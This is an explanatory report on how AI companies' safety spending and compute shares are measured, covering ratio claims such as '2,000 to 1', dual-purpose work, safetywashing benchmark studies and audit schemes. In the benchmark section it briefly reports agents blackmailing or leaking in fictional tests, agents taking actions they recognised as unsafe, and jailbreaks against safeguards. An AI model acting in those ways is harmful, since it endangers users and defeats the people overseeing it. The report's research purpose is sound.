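| Two-thirds | 6% | 4% |
| One-third | 6% | 2% |

EconoTimes reports a compute expense for the first half of 2026 that works out to about $395 million every eight days. At that rate, safety research used between $8 million and $16 million of compute in the period that Anthropic measured.

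In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of all compute. If Anthropic's classifiers took the same share, safety would account for 6 to 8% of its compute, and at least half of that would go to screening rather than research.

### Where research ends and inference begins

R&D and inference have become harder to separate as AI companies use their own models for research. According to IT之家, Anthropic found that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than that of other teams.

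When a researcher asks an agent to run an experiment, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is R&D. Dean and Larsen's proposed sample log for companies has separate categories for R&D, inference for outside users, inference inside the company, and monitoring. A company that put all its agents' work under inference would report less R&D compute than one that sorted the same work by purpose.

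This choice can also change the safety share. Suppose again that AI-based work makes up a quarter of Anthropic's R&D compute, and that all of it is running agents. If the company counted that quarter as inference instead, safety's share of the remaining R&D compute would be 4% rather than 6%, even though the chips would be doing the same work.

How a company divides its chips between research and customers also matters when it wants to give safety more. Gan's model company could double its safety research by taking compute from either customers or capability research:

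| Source of the extra 5% | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Safety's share of research | Capabilities-to-safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9.1% | 10 to 1 |
| Customers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 16.7% | 5 to 1 |
| Capability research | 45% | 10% | 45% | 18.2% | 4.5 to 1 |

The results look almost the same, but in Gan's model, taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also makes customers wait for better models.

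Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety achieves nearly as much as also cutting capability research. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers early on reduces the chance to 51%. Cutting capability research as well reduces it by less than one more percentage point. The 75% and the rate at which extra compute makes AI safer are both assumptions, so the numbers only illustrate how the two options compare.

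Safety's share can also rise without a company doing more safety work. Dean and Larsen imagine a company that agrees to slow down and cuts capabilities R&D from 66% of its compute to 20%, with 51% now going to customers. If its other R&D stayed at 4% of all compute and was all safety research, safety's share of R&D would rise from about 6% to about 17%. People who want slower development would count that as a success, even though safety researchers would have no more chips than before.

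### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI probably promised safety a smaller share of its compute than Anthropic gives it, even though OpenAI's headline figure is three times as large. The fourth year of OpenAI's promise began in July 2026, the month of Anthropic's measurement. In the growth example, the three readings of the promise that count only the July 2023 chips come to between 0.2 and 0.7% of OpenAI's compute in that year. Anthropic's safety research took 2 to 4% of its compute, a share 3 to 20 times as large.

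These figures don't show that Anthropic gives safety a larger share of its compute than OpenAI does. OpenAI's promise covered only superintelligence alignment and came on top of its other safety work, while Anthropic's figure covers all safety research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes and sees the lack of a common method as an obstacle to comparing companies. The lack of independent checks is another obstacle, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its numbers.

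The choice of total would matter even more for Google and Meta, which use much of their AI compute for other businesses. Suppose Google DeepMind received a quarter of Google's machine-learning compute, used half of that for R&D and gave safety 6% of its R&D compute, the same share as Anthropic. Safety research would then take 0.75% of Google's machine-learning compute, less than half of its share of Anthropic's total compute.

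Renting complicates the comparison further. Anthropic rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, so counting compute by who owns the chips would attribute any safety research Anthropic runs there to xAI. Counting it by who uses the chips makes more sense if the aim is to learn what each developer chooses to work on.

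## Where do "2,000 to 1" and similar claims come from?

In spring 2026 Tristan Harris told podcast audiences that $2,000 goes into making AI more powerful for every $1 that goes into making it safe. He credited the estimate to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Harris gave no date or calculation, and the ratio does not appear in three public statements Russell made about AI and its safety. Some real figures give a ratio near 2,000 to 1, but only when the AI spending counted includes data centres or investment of every kind, most of which doesn't pay for making models more capable.

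### What Harris said

Harris said on Chris Williamson's podcast *Modern Wisdom* that there was "currently a 2,000-to-1 gap estimated by Stuart Russell" between the money for making AI more powerful and the money for making it "controllable, aligned, or safe", according to a transcript dated 2 April from The Singju Post (2026). He was promoting *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers of AI. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticised the design of social media before it turned to AI.

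So the unit is money, but Harris didn't specify a country or a year, or say whether "more powerful" includes the chips used to answer customers' questions. The year matters a good deal. Epoch AI finds that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by 70% a year. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold in three years. Safety funding is growing too, so an estimate Russell made in 2023 could be far too low or far too high by 2026.

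Harris then asked what happens when you accelerate a car by 2,000 times and don't steer. This changes the claim, because spending 2,000 times as much doesn't make anything 2,000 times as fast, and spending $1 on safety for every $2,000 on capabilities isn't the same as not steering at all.

### How others repeated it

Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of the same episode, attributes the figure directly to Russell, although its writer got it from Harris. A reader could reasonably take it for a documented statement by Russell.

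In a summary of a Harris interview on Summify, a site that summarises recordings, the $1 goes to "AI safety research". That is narrower than making AI controllable, aligned or safe, because it excludes work such as screening customers' requests for misuse. Counting only research would halve the safety share at Dean and Larsen's imaginary company. Harris may have used the narrower wording himself in the interview.

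StationLM also lists a 2,000 to 1 spending gap in its summary of Harris's appearance on the podcast *Making Sense* eight days later. A web search for the ratio therefore turns up several pages that seem to confirm one another, but they all rely on Harris.

### What Russell has said about spending

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, compared AI investment with the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research in most sciences, rather than with spending on safety. He told a US Senate forum that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop AGI, which he put at about ten times the foundation's budget for the same period. He cited a Financial Times article by Ian Hogarth, then head of the British government's AI taskforce, for the $20 billion, and readers can check both figures.

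In a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum a few months earlier, he compared AI with the nuclear industry without giving figures. In the nuclear industry, he said, "almost all the energy and effort goes into safety", whereas the vast majority of people developing AI don't think about safety at all.

In a talk the next year, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell mentioned discussions of investing a trillion dollars in a coming generation of data centres, again without giving a figure for safety. He also called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it suggests that someone builds the system and someone else makes it safe afterwards. He wanted developers to build systems that are safe by design, as aircraft makers do. If the industry followed his advice, much of the same engineering would improve both capabilities and safety, so nobody could divide the budget neatly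 between them. He could still have used a spending ratio to describe the industry as it is.

Russell may well have made the estimate somewhere else. He gave an interview to the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025, and Williamson mentioned that Russell had also been on *Modern Wisdom*. Harris could also have heard it from him in conversation. But without Russell's own words, nobody can tell what he counted or whether Harris repeated the estimate correctly.

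### Which figures would give 2,000 to 1

Another way to test the claim is to divide a figure for AI spending by 2,000 and check whether the world spent about that much on safety.

Several figures are candidates. The Council on Foreign Relations puts American private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024. *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), bigdegenenergy's summary of a podcast interview, reports that Russell himself put investment in AGI at about $500 billion. Fortune (2026), in a February article that quoted Russell on the AI race, reported that analysts expected American capital expenditure on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. The last row of the table uses the rough estimate, from the discussion of capital expenditure above, that five leading developers' research cost about $30 billion in 2025.

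| AI spending | Amount | Safety spending needed for 2,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by eight AGI developers, first quarter of 2023 | $20 billion | $10 million |
| US private investment in AI, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $55 million |
| Investment in AGI, according to Russell in 2025 | $500 billion | $250 million |
| US capital expenditure on AI, 2026 | $600 billion | $300 million |
| Research at five leading developers, 2025 | $30 billion | $15 million |

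The $500 billion row fits best. EA Crux Project guessed that philanthropists gave $150 to $250 million to AI safety in 2025, and the top of that range gives exactly 2,000 to 1. Russell could have made this calculation, but there is no record that he did. The calculation depends on a low estimate of safety funding. With the $566 million of grants that Manifund lists for 2025, the ratio falls to 883 to 1, and adding $400 million for safety budgets inside AI companies lowers it to 518 to 1. If the $500 billion covers several years of investment, the yearly ratio is lower still.

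The 2023 figures could also have produced a similar ratio. Safety spending of $10 million a quarter is $40 million a year, or $100,000 for each of the 400 people McAleese counted in the field in 2022. That is too little, because some of them worked at well-funded AI companies. At $200,000 each, the ratio would have been 1,000 to 1, which is at least the right order of magnitude if capabilities investment is measured as money raised from investors in one unusually busy quarter.

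The claim was harder to defend by 2026. If the funders on Manifund's list give the $1.85 billion they plan to, the $600 billion of American capital expenditure will be 324 times their grants.

The research row is closest to what Harris described, since research and training make AI more powerful, but it fits the 2,000 to 1 ratio worst. For the ratio to hold, safety spending would have had to be $15 million in 2025, and the grants alone were 38 times that.

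Harris also said in the interview that trillions of dollars were going into AI. If he meant $2 trillion, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 would put safety spending at $1 billion, close to the combined total for grants and company budgets in 2025. But $2 trillion is about twice what Epoch AI expects the world to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026, so it would have to cover several years, while the safety total covers only one.

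There are so many figures to choose from that someone who wants a ratio of 2,000 to 1 can usually find two that produce it. Finding such a pair is therefore weak evidence of how the claim arose.

### The Longterm Wiki's 10,000 to 1

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site about AI risk, has an even larger ratio on one of its pages, and this time the inputs are there to check. The page compares more than $100 billion of spending on AI with $250 to $400 million on safety and puts the ratio at 10,000 to 1. The division gives something else:

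- $100 billion ÷ $400 million = 250
- $100 billion ÷ $250 million = 400

The stated ratio of 10,000 to 1 is 25 to 40 times too high. The words "more than" don't account for the gap, because AI spending would have to be at least $2.5 trillion to reach that ratio with the same safety spending, or safety spending would have to be only $10 million.

Other pages on the same site put the ratio at about 100 to 1. That doesn't follow from the same figures either, since it would require $1 billion of safety spending, or only $25 to $40 billion of spending on AI. However, research at the five leading developers costs roughly $30 billion, and dividing that by the wiki's range for safety gives a ratio between 75 and 120 to 1. So "about 100 to 1" is reasonable for research spending, and between 250 and 400 to 1 is reasonable for a wider total. Nothing on the page supports 10,000 to 1, which is 100 times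 the ratio given elsewhere on the site.

### Older and rival versions

People made similar comparisons long before AI companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. In February 2017, a commenter in the online discussion *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* wrote that AI research got "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research. The commenter added that it would be weird to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure that it does what it should.

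Turning 100 to 1 into 1% is fine, but the comment gives no amounts or source. It also refers to funding in one sentence and effort in the next, and the two can differ widely when one kind of work needs expensive chips. AI research in 2017 included speech recognition, medical imaging and much else, so it was not a single project.

A comparison in the same discussion helps explain why these ratios are so large. Civil engineers have no special name for building bridges that don't fall down, so most of their safety work counts as ordinary engineering. A ratio of bridge engineering to "bridge safety" would therefore look terrible even if every bridge were sound. According to the discussion, AI is different because making systems do what people want is an unsolved problem that researchers had mostly left off their agenda. If that was true in 2017, the low share of safety work reflected real neglect.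 That share becomes a poorer guide to neglect as AI developers build more of their safety work into ordinary development.

*The AI Doc* gives another 100 to 1 ratio, based on headcount. According to Briefly's *I saw the AI apocalypse documentary*, which summarises an article on the film, 20,000 people work on AI and fewer than 200 work on safety. The safety figure is low, since McAleese counted about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, which would make the ratio 33 to 1. Harris himself used a higher figure on *Making Sense*. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he recalled that when people at AI companies asked him for help in January 2023, he wondered why the 1,000 people already working on AI safety and governance weren't handling it.

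Harris helped to bring the film about, and he quoted 2,000 to 1 while promoting it. The two ratios are compatible, because one counts people and the other counts money:

money ratio = people ratio × (money per AI worker ÷ money per safety worker)

If the ratio is 100 to 1 in people and 2,000 to 1 in money, spending per person would be 20 times higher in AI than in safety. That is plausible if the money includes data centres. But anyone who forgets whether a ratio refers to people or money could be wrong by a factor of 20.

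Confusing papers with money would cause an error at least as large. Bengio and colleagues' figure is 1 to 3% of publications. If it were a share of spending, the ratio would be between 32 to 1 and 99 to 1, which is 20 to 60 times smaller than Harris's.

### How well each claim holds up

In the next table, a claim counts as sourced if it comes with figures or with a statement that readers can trace. It counts as reproducible if readers can calculate the stated ratio from those figures.

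| Claim | What it compares | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 1, Harris | Money, no year given | Unsourced | Harris named Russell but no statement or calculation |
| 10,000 to 1, Longterm Wiki | Money | Sourced but not reproducible | The page's own figures give 250 to 400 to 1 |
| 100 to 1, 2017 discussion | Research funding | Unsourced | The commenter gave no amounts |
| 100 to 1, *The AI Doc* | People | Unsourced as Briefly retells it | The summary gives two round numbers and no count behind them |

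Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1 is better supported, since his two inputs give roughly that ratio. The figure of "1 to 3%" of publications has a source, but its upper end can't be reproduced.

An unsourced claim may still be true. If someone finds Russell's statement, the grade for 2,000 to 1 will improve, and if he published his inputs, the claim could become the best-documented one in the table.

Of the mistakes behind these claims, the Longterm Wiki's division error distorts the ratio most, by a factor of 25 to 40, and is the easiest to catch. Mismatched scope is harder to notice and can inflate a ratio ninefold when someone compares safety spending with spending on all AI infrastructure instead of on research.

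Repeating the number makes it look better supported than it is. Neither Harris nor Russell is known to have cited a page that took the ratio from Harris, which would make the sourcing circular. But Shortform's wording could easily lead to that. A journalist could quote the page as evidence of Russell's view, and Harris could later cite the journalist.

### When a rough number is good enough

In fairness to Harris, he was speaking on a podcast, which is a poor place to explain depreciation or the difference between grants and company budgets. His main point was that the world spends far more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, and every reasonable count of the money supports that. Even the lowest of the spending comparisons for 2025 gives a ratio of 20 to 1.

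His argument didn't depend on the exact figure either. He thought AI developers should go slowly because alignment doesn't happen by default and existing models already misbehave. Someone who accepts those premises when the ratio is 2,000 to 1 would probably accept them if it were 200 to 1. Similarly, a writer could correct the Longterm Wiki's figure from 10,000 to 1 to 300 to 1 and leave most of the surrounding argument alone.

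A slogan with a bad number gives opponents an easy way to dismiss the whole argument. It also misleads anyone who uses it to decide how much to spend. At 2,000 to 1, safety gets 0.05% of the total, so a campaigner who demanded 1% would be asking for about a 20-fold increase. At 53 to 1, the ratio of research spending to grants in 2025, safety already gets 1.9%, so the same demand would mean a cut of nearly half.

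## How should work that serves both safety and capabilities be counted?

Some work makes a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can teach it to refuse to help with a crime and to write better code. Anyone who compares safety investment with capabilities investment has to decide how to count this work, and the choice can change the ratio severalfold even when spending stays the same.

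The total doesn't depend on that choice. The ratio does, because moving a project from capabilities to safety makes one side smaller and the other larger. Let S be the resources for work that serves only safety, C the resources for work that serves only capabilities, and D the resources for work that serves both. The ratio is (C + D)/S if all the dual-purpose work counts as capabilities, and C/(S + D) if it all counts as safety. Suppose that S is 4, D is 16 and C is 80:

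| Where the 16 goes | Calculation | Capabilities-to-safety ratio | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 96 ÷ 4 | 24 to 1 | 4% |
| Neither side | 80 ÷ 4 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Half to each side | 88 ÷ 12 | 7.3 to 1 | 12% |
| Both sides in full | 96 ÷ 20 | 4.8 to 1 | 17% |
| Safety | 80 ÷ 20 | 4 to 1 | 20% |

Splitting the 16 evenly is less neutral than it looks, because it gives a ratio much closer to 4 than to 24. Adding 8 to each side triples the safety figure but hardly changes the capabilities figure.

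Dividing the highest ratio by the lowest gives (1 + D/C) × (1 + D/S), which here is 1.2 × 5, or 6. Nearly all the spread comes from D/S, so the choice matters most when there is much more dual-purpose work than pure safety work. If D were only 2 and C were 94, the ratio would lie between 15.7 to 1 and 24 to 1.

Published figures count dual-purpose work differently. Anthropic left it out of its 6% for safety but kept it in the total, which has the same effect as counting it as capabilities. EA Crux Project's estimate of companies' safety budgets, by contrast, includes training from human feedback.

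### The disputed items

Training from human feedback is the hardest case. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against it. Defenders say that a model's abilities differ from its willingness to be directed, and that a model could keep its abilities in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Critics reply that people prefer smarter answers, so training a model to please them also makes it smarter. They add that these preferences mostly concern business tasks such as summarising and copy-editing.

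Interpretability research could reveal that a model is deceiving its users even when its answers look fine. It could also help engineers understand why a model fails at arithmetic, or suggest a more efficient design. For most interpretability projects, these capability gains are only possibilities, while training from human feedback improves products directly.

A filter against misuse doesn't make a model more capable, but it may allow a company to sell one that would otherwise be too dangerous to release. Most of the filter's cost comes from running it for every customer, which a count of research leaves out.

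Robustness covers two kinds of work that have little in common. A self-driving car that fails in heavy rain isn't ready to sell, so making it cope with rain improves both the product and its safety. Making a chatbot resist jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around its safeguards, does much less for an ordinary customer. Ren and colleagues recount the analogy that being able to tolerate more poisons would not make a person noticeably more intelligent.

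Companies run capability evaluations to learn, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They need the answer to choose safeguards. But engineers can use the same kind of test to see what to improve, and they can turn a test with automatic scoring into a training exercise. Dean and Larsen therefore classify evaluations by whether they have significant side effects on capabilities.

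Security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from thieves who could remove its safeguards. It also keeps capabilities from spreading. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) treats theft as one way Chinese companies could benefit from American progress. Security doesn't make the model more capable, but it preserves the company's lead over competitors. Any business with valuable secrets would pay for some security anyway, so counting the whole security budget as AI safety overstates how much extra the company spends on safety.

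### Counting by purpose

The simplest rule is to ask why people do the work. McAleese's count of safety researchers comes close to this, since he looked for organisations and teams that aim to reduce existential risk. A company can apply the rule easily because it already knows which team runs each project.

The rule overcounts safety work when the safety label brings rewards. Ren and colleagues describe how work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher gets the label by default, even if the same paper by other people would be considered ordinary capabilities research. Companies also want to look responsible, and researchers want to appeal to funders who support safety. Even a project with a sincere safety purpose can fail to make anything safer.

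Judging by purpose also misses safety work that people do for other reasons. If customers complain that an agent deletes files and an engineer fixes the problem, the agent becomes safer even though the engineer was only trying to improve the product.

### Counting by subject

ETO classifies papers by what they are mainly about, so a short assessment of social impact at the end of a technical paper doesn't make it safety research.

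ETO's definition of safety research requires the subject to bear directly on how a deployed system behaves. A method for making a system follow a particular moral theory probably qualifies, but an argument that the theory is better than another probably doesn't. A paper on how widespread AI use might eventually destabilise governments doesn't count, because the harm is too indirect.

This rule overcounts safety work by including subjects that companies would pursue anyway, such as systems that work well with people. ETO partly corrects for this by treating a paper as less likely to be about safety if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value. The rule also misses work that is useful for safety but on an excluded subject. Outsiders can still apply it more easily than a rule about purpose, because a paper's subject is easier to determine than its authors' motives.

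### Counting by effect

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects", regardless of the work's purpose or subject. This even includes compute used for customers' conversations that a company later uses for training.

Taken literally, the rule greatly overcounts capabilities work, because researchers learn something about models from nearly any successful safety project, and some of that knowledge will help improve the models. Dean and Larsen are somewhat less strict in practice, since their category for other R&D allows work with "minimal" effects on capabilities, and they acknowledge many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use the exempt compute to advance capabilities much.

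The rule can also undercount capabilities, because effects may appear years later. Someone who classified research on human feedback when it was new could not have known how much it would improve commercial chatbots.

Westover and Sheffield exempt what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development. They say nobody can perfectly classify whether an activity will end up improving capabilities, and they treat work that uses little compute as negligible. Treating such work as negligible makes sense for a limit on compute but not for a headcount, where a researcher who uses few chips still counts as one person.

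Ren and colleagues offer a different test of effects. They look for "differential safety progress", meaning technical advances that improve a model's safety disproportionately more than its other properties. A training method that makes a model much harder to misuse and slightly better at mathematics could pass this test, but Dean and Larsen would probably count it as capabilities.

Here is how the rules would probably classify the disputed items. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

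| Work | By purpose | By subject (ETO) | By effect (Dean and Larsen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Depends on the team | Usually safety | Capabilities |
| Interpretability | Usually safety | Safety | Depends on whether it helps to improve models |
| Filters against misuse | Safety | Safety, but only the research | Not capabilities |
| Robustness to unusual conditions | Depends on the team | Safety | Capabilities |
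| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | Safety if they concern deployed systems | Depends on how the company uses the results |
| Security against theft | Depends on the team | Probably not safety | Not capabilities |

### Whether safety scores track capability

To judge work by its effects, people need a way to measure safety separately from capability. Ren and colleagues ran the first large test of whether the usual safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method) do this.

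They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's standardised score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

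Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with safer models scored higher. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The team called any correlation below 0.4 low.

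| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| The same | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowing everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answering hard questions, for research on supervising superhuman AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Coping with altered or misleading text | Three benchmarks | 0.46 to 0.82 |
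| Avoiding bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general capability. Scores on many of them also rose with training compute. A company could therefore improve its safety scores by training a larger model and present the result as safety progress, which the team calls safetywashing.

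The negative correlations matter as much for deciding what to count. More capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ordinary progress in capabilities won't fix these problems, so there is a stronger case for counting work on them as safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that people may judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 can't design a weapon.

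With only 26 models, the weaker correlations are uncertain. If two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 about one time in twenty. All three bias correlations fall between those values, so there may be no relationship. The correlations around 0.8 are much too strong to be chance, although models from the same family aren't fully independent evidence.

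### What a high correlation leaves open

A safety score can track capability across models and still measure a real safety improvement within one model. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of it, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time has zero calibration error and a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A stronger model that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time also has zero calibration error, but its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model gets a better score even though both are perfectly calibrated.

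Across the chat models, results on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score can still fairly compare two ways of calibrating the same model. Ren and colleagues considered asking researchers to hold the model constant, but expected people to ignore such a norm once a benchmark became popular.

"Around half" is a share of benchmarks, unweighted by the people or money behind them, so it isn't the proportion of safety research that is really capabilities research. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency, so their results don't show how to count interpretability.

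### Later tests of the same question

Two studies in 2026 extended this work. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models scored too similarly or the answer format distorted the scores. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. The patterns were broadly the same in models released before and after October 2024.

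One popular bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions that can't be answered from the text provided. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym, then have to say which of them is strong. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might one that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. The BBQ score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

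Refusal was an exception. Models that did well on benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks that penalise refusing harmless ones. Work that improves both scores would be better evidence of safety progress than work that just makes a model refuse more often.

Desai and colleagues also found that scoring method was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks would agree. Some of the agreement between safety and capability scores may therefore come from shared multiple-choice formats. This weakens the case for treating every high correlation as proof that a safety benchmark measures capability.

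In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the safety of AI agents by running four benchmarks on up to 22 models. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, one of them GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had included because researchers used it for safety experiments. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded that comparison from 21 models to 40, but the data couldn't show whether the relationship had really changed.

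The choice of metric mattered here too. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Capability, as measured by the other knowledge test, correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of record, but at 0.16 with accuracy on the safe records alone. A program that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's main score.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores could differ in safety depending on who made them. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability, though the study wasn't designed to prove it.

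Evidence from AI agents also supports the distinction Ren and colleagues drew between knowing what is right and doing it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and reports that, in several of them, agents recognised an action as unsafe but took it anyway. Teaching a model more about ethics may therefore improve its score on a knowledge test without making its behaviour safer, so a count based on the effects of work shouldn't automatically classify such teaching as safety work.

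### When to report a range

A range is better than a single ratio when there is much dual-purpose work compared with pure safety work and readers want the figure for different reasons. In the example with 4, 16 and 80, someone who wants to slow AI development needs the 24 to 1 ratio, because it counts all the work that speeds development up, while someone who wants to know how much work helps make models safer needs the 4 to 1 ratio.

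Reporting both ratios also helps when comparing companies. Suppose a second company has 10 units of pure safety work, 2 of dual-purpose work and 88 of pure capabilities work. Its ratio of capabilities to safety work is 9 to 1 if dual-purpose work counts as capabilities, and 7.3 to 1 if it counts as safety. The second company looks better than the first under the first definition and worse under the second. If only one ratio were published, the choice of definition would determine which company looked better.

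A range can also show whether a trend depends on how dual-purpose work is counted. If the first company moves to 5 units of safety, 20 of dual-purpose work and 75 of capabilities, its range becomes 19 to 3 instead of 24 to 4. Safety has gained under any division of the dual-purpose work, provided the same division is used in both years. If the company moves to 3, 25 and 72 instead, the high end rises to 32 and the low end falls to 2.6, so whether safety has gained depends on how the dual-purpose work is divided.

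Readers need separate figures for S, D and C to calculate a range. A company that reports only capabilities and non-capabilities work hides the size of D. Casper and colleagues note that companies have no standard method for deciding which activities to include when they account for cost and compute, so a company that reports D should also list the activities it counted there.

The size of D also matters to whether companies should commit to a fixed safety share. In Gan's model, making that commitment before knowing how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capability.

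A single rule is better than a range when people have to act on the result. Under a legal limit on capabilities compute, each job needs one classification, and a regulator who accepted the more convenient end of a range would encourage companies to relabel their work. A strict rule based on effect suits such a limit, but it would be a poor basis for a minimum safety budget because companies would get no credit for safety work that also improves their models.

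## Can outsiders check what a company says it spends on safety?

Outsiders cannot yet verify what a company says it spends on safety. None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a company to publish how much staff, money or compute it devotes to safety, and checking a figure that a company volunteers requires records that only the company has. For example, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, but the estimate relies on the company's own classification of its work. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way for auditors to check such figures, and Anthropic has started to let outside evaluators see some of its internal data.

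### From logs to an audit

Dean and Larsen want every frontier AI company to publish how it divides its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and want an independent auditor to verify the figures. Their scheme has four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and verification.

The company starts by logging everything that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For an R&D job, the entry also links to the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments back to its origin. For customer conversations, the log records whether the company later trains on them. If a customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company keeps no copy of conversations, the log omits their text, so an auditor could see how much compute the customer used but not what for.

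Next, AI models and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, counting a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all. The company then converts the hours to H100-equivalents and adds them up.

Converting hours on different chips to a common unit can change the safety share considerably. Suppose safety researchers use 10,000 hours on H100s while everyone else uses 90,000 hours on a newer chip. Safety gets 10% of the hours, but if an hour on the newer chip counts as 2.5 H100-hours, its share is 10,000 of 235,000, or 4.3%. If an hour counts as 4, the share is 2.7%. A new chip may also be four times as fast at one kind of job and only twice as fast at another, so no single conversion rate is correct for every job. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the rates they use.

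The company also has to estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips that are out of service and new racks that are not yet in use. Installing a large data centre would lower safety's share of the company's total compute before any jobs had run there.

The published disclosure would contain the totals, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be sampled.

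Even a sample of 30 would reveal large mistakes. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capabilities work, the chance that 30 independent draws would include at least one example of it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure but 97% over six, which would take 12 weeks. Readers would still have to recognise the work as capabilities work from the company's own description.

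Finally, a third party audits the disclosure. Lifland divides the audit into two tasks: checking that the compute the auditors can see follows the claimed split, and checking that the company is using no other compute.

### Three safety shares from one disclosure

Dean and Larsen's invented company would disclose this split:

| Use of compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
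| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They also show the same company after it has slowed down. Capabilities R&D then takes 19% of its compute, other R&D 11% and filters 11%. If all the "other R&D" is still safety research, the company's three possible safety shares rise by very different amounts:

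| What counts as safety, and the total | Before | After | Calculation after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, as a share of all compute | 4% | 11% | 11 ÷ 100 |
| Safety research, as a share of R&D compute | 5.9% | 37% | 11 ÷ (19 + 11) |
| Safety research and filters, as a share of all compute | 8% | 22% | (11 + 11) ÷ 100 |

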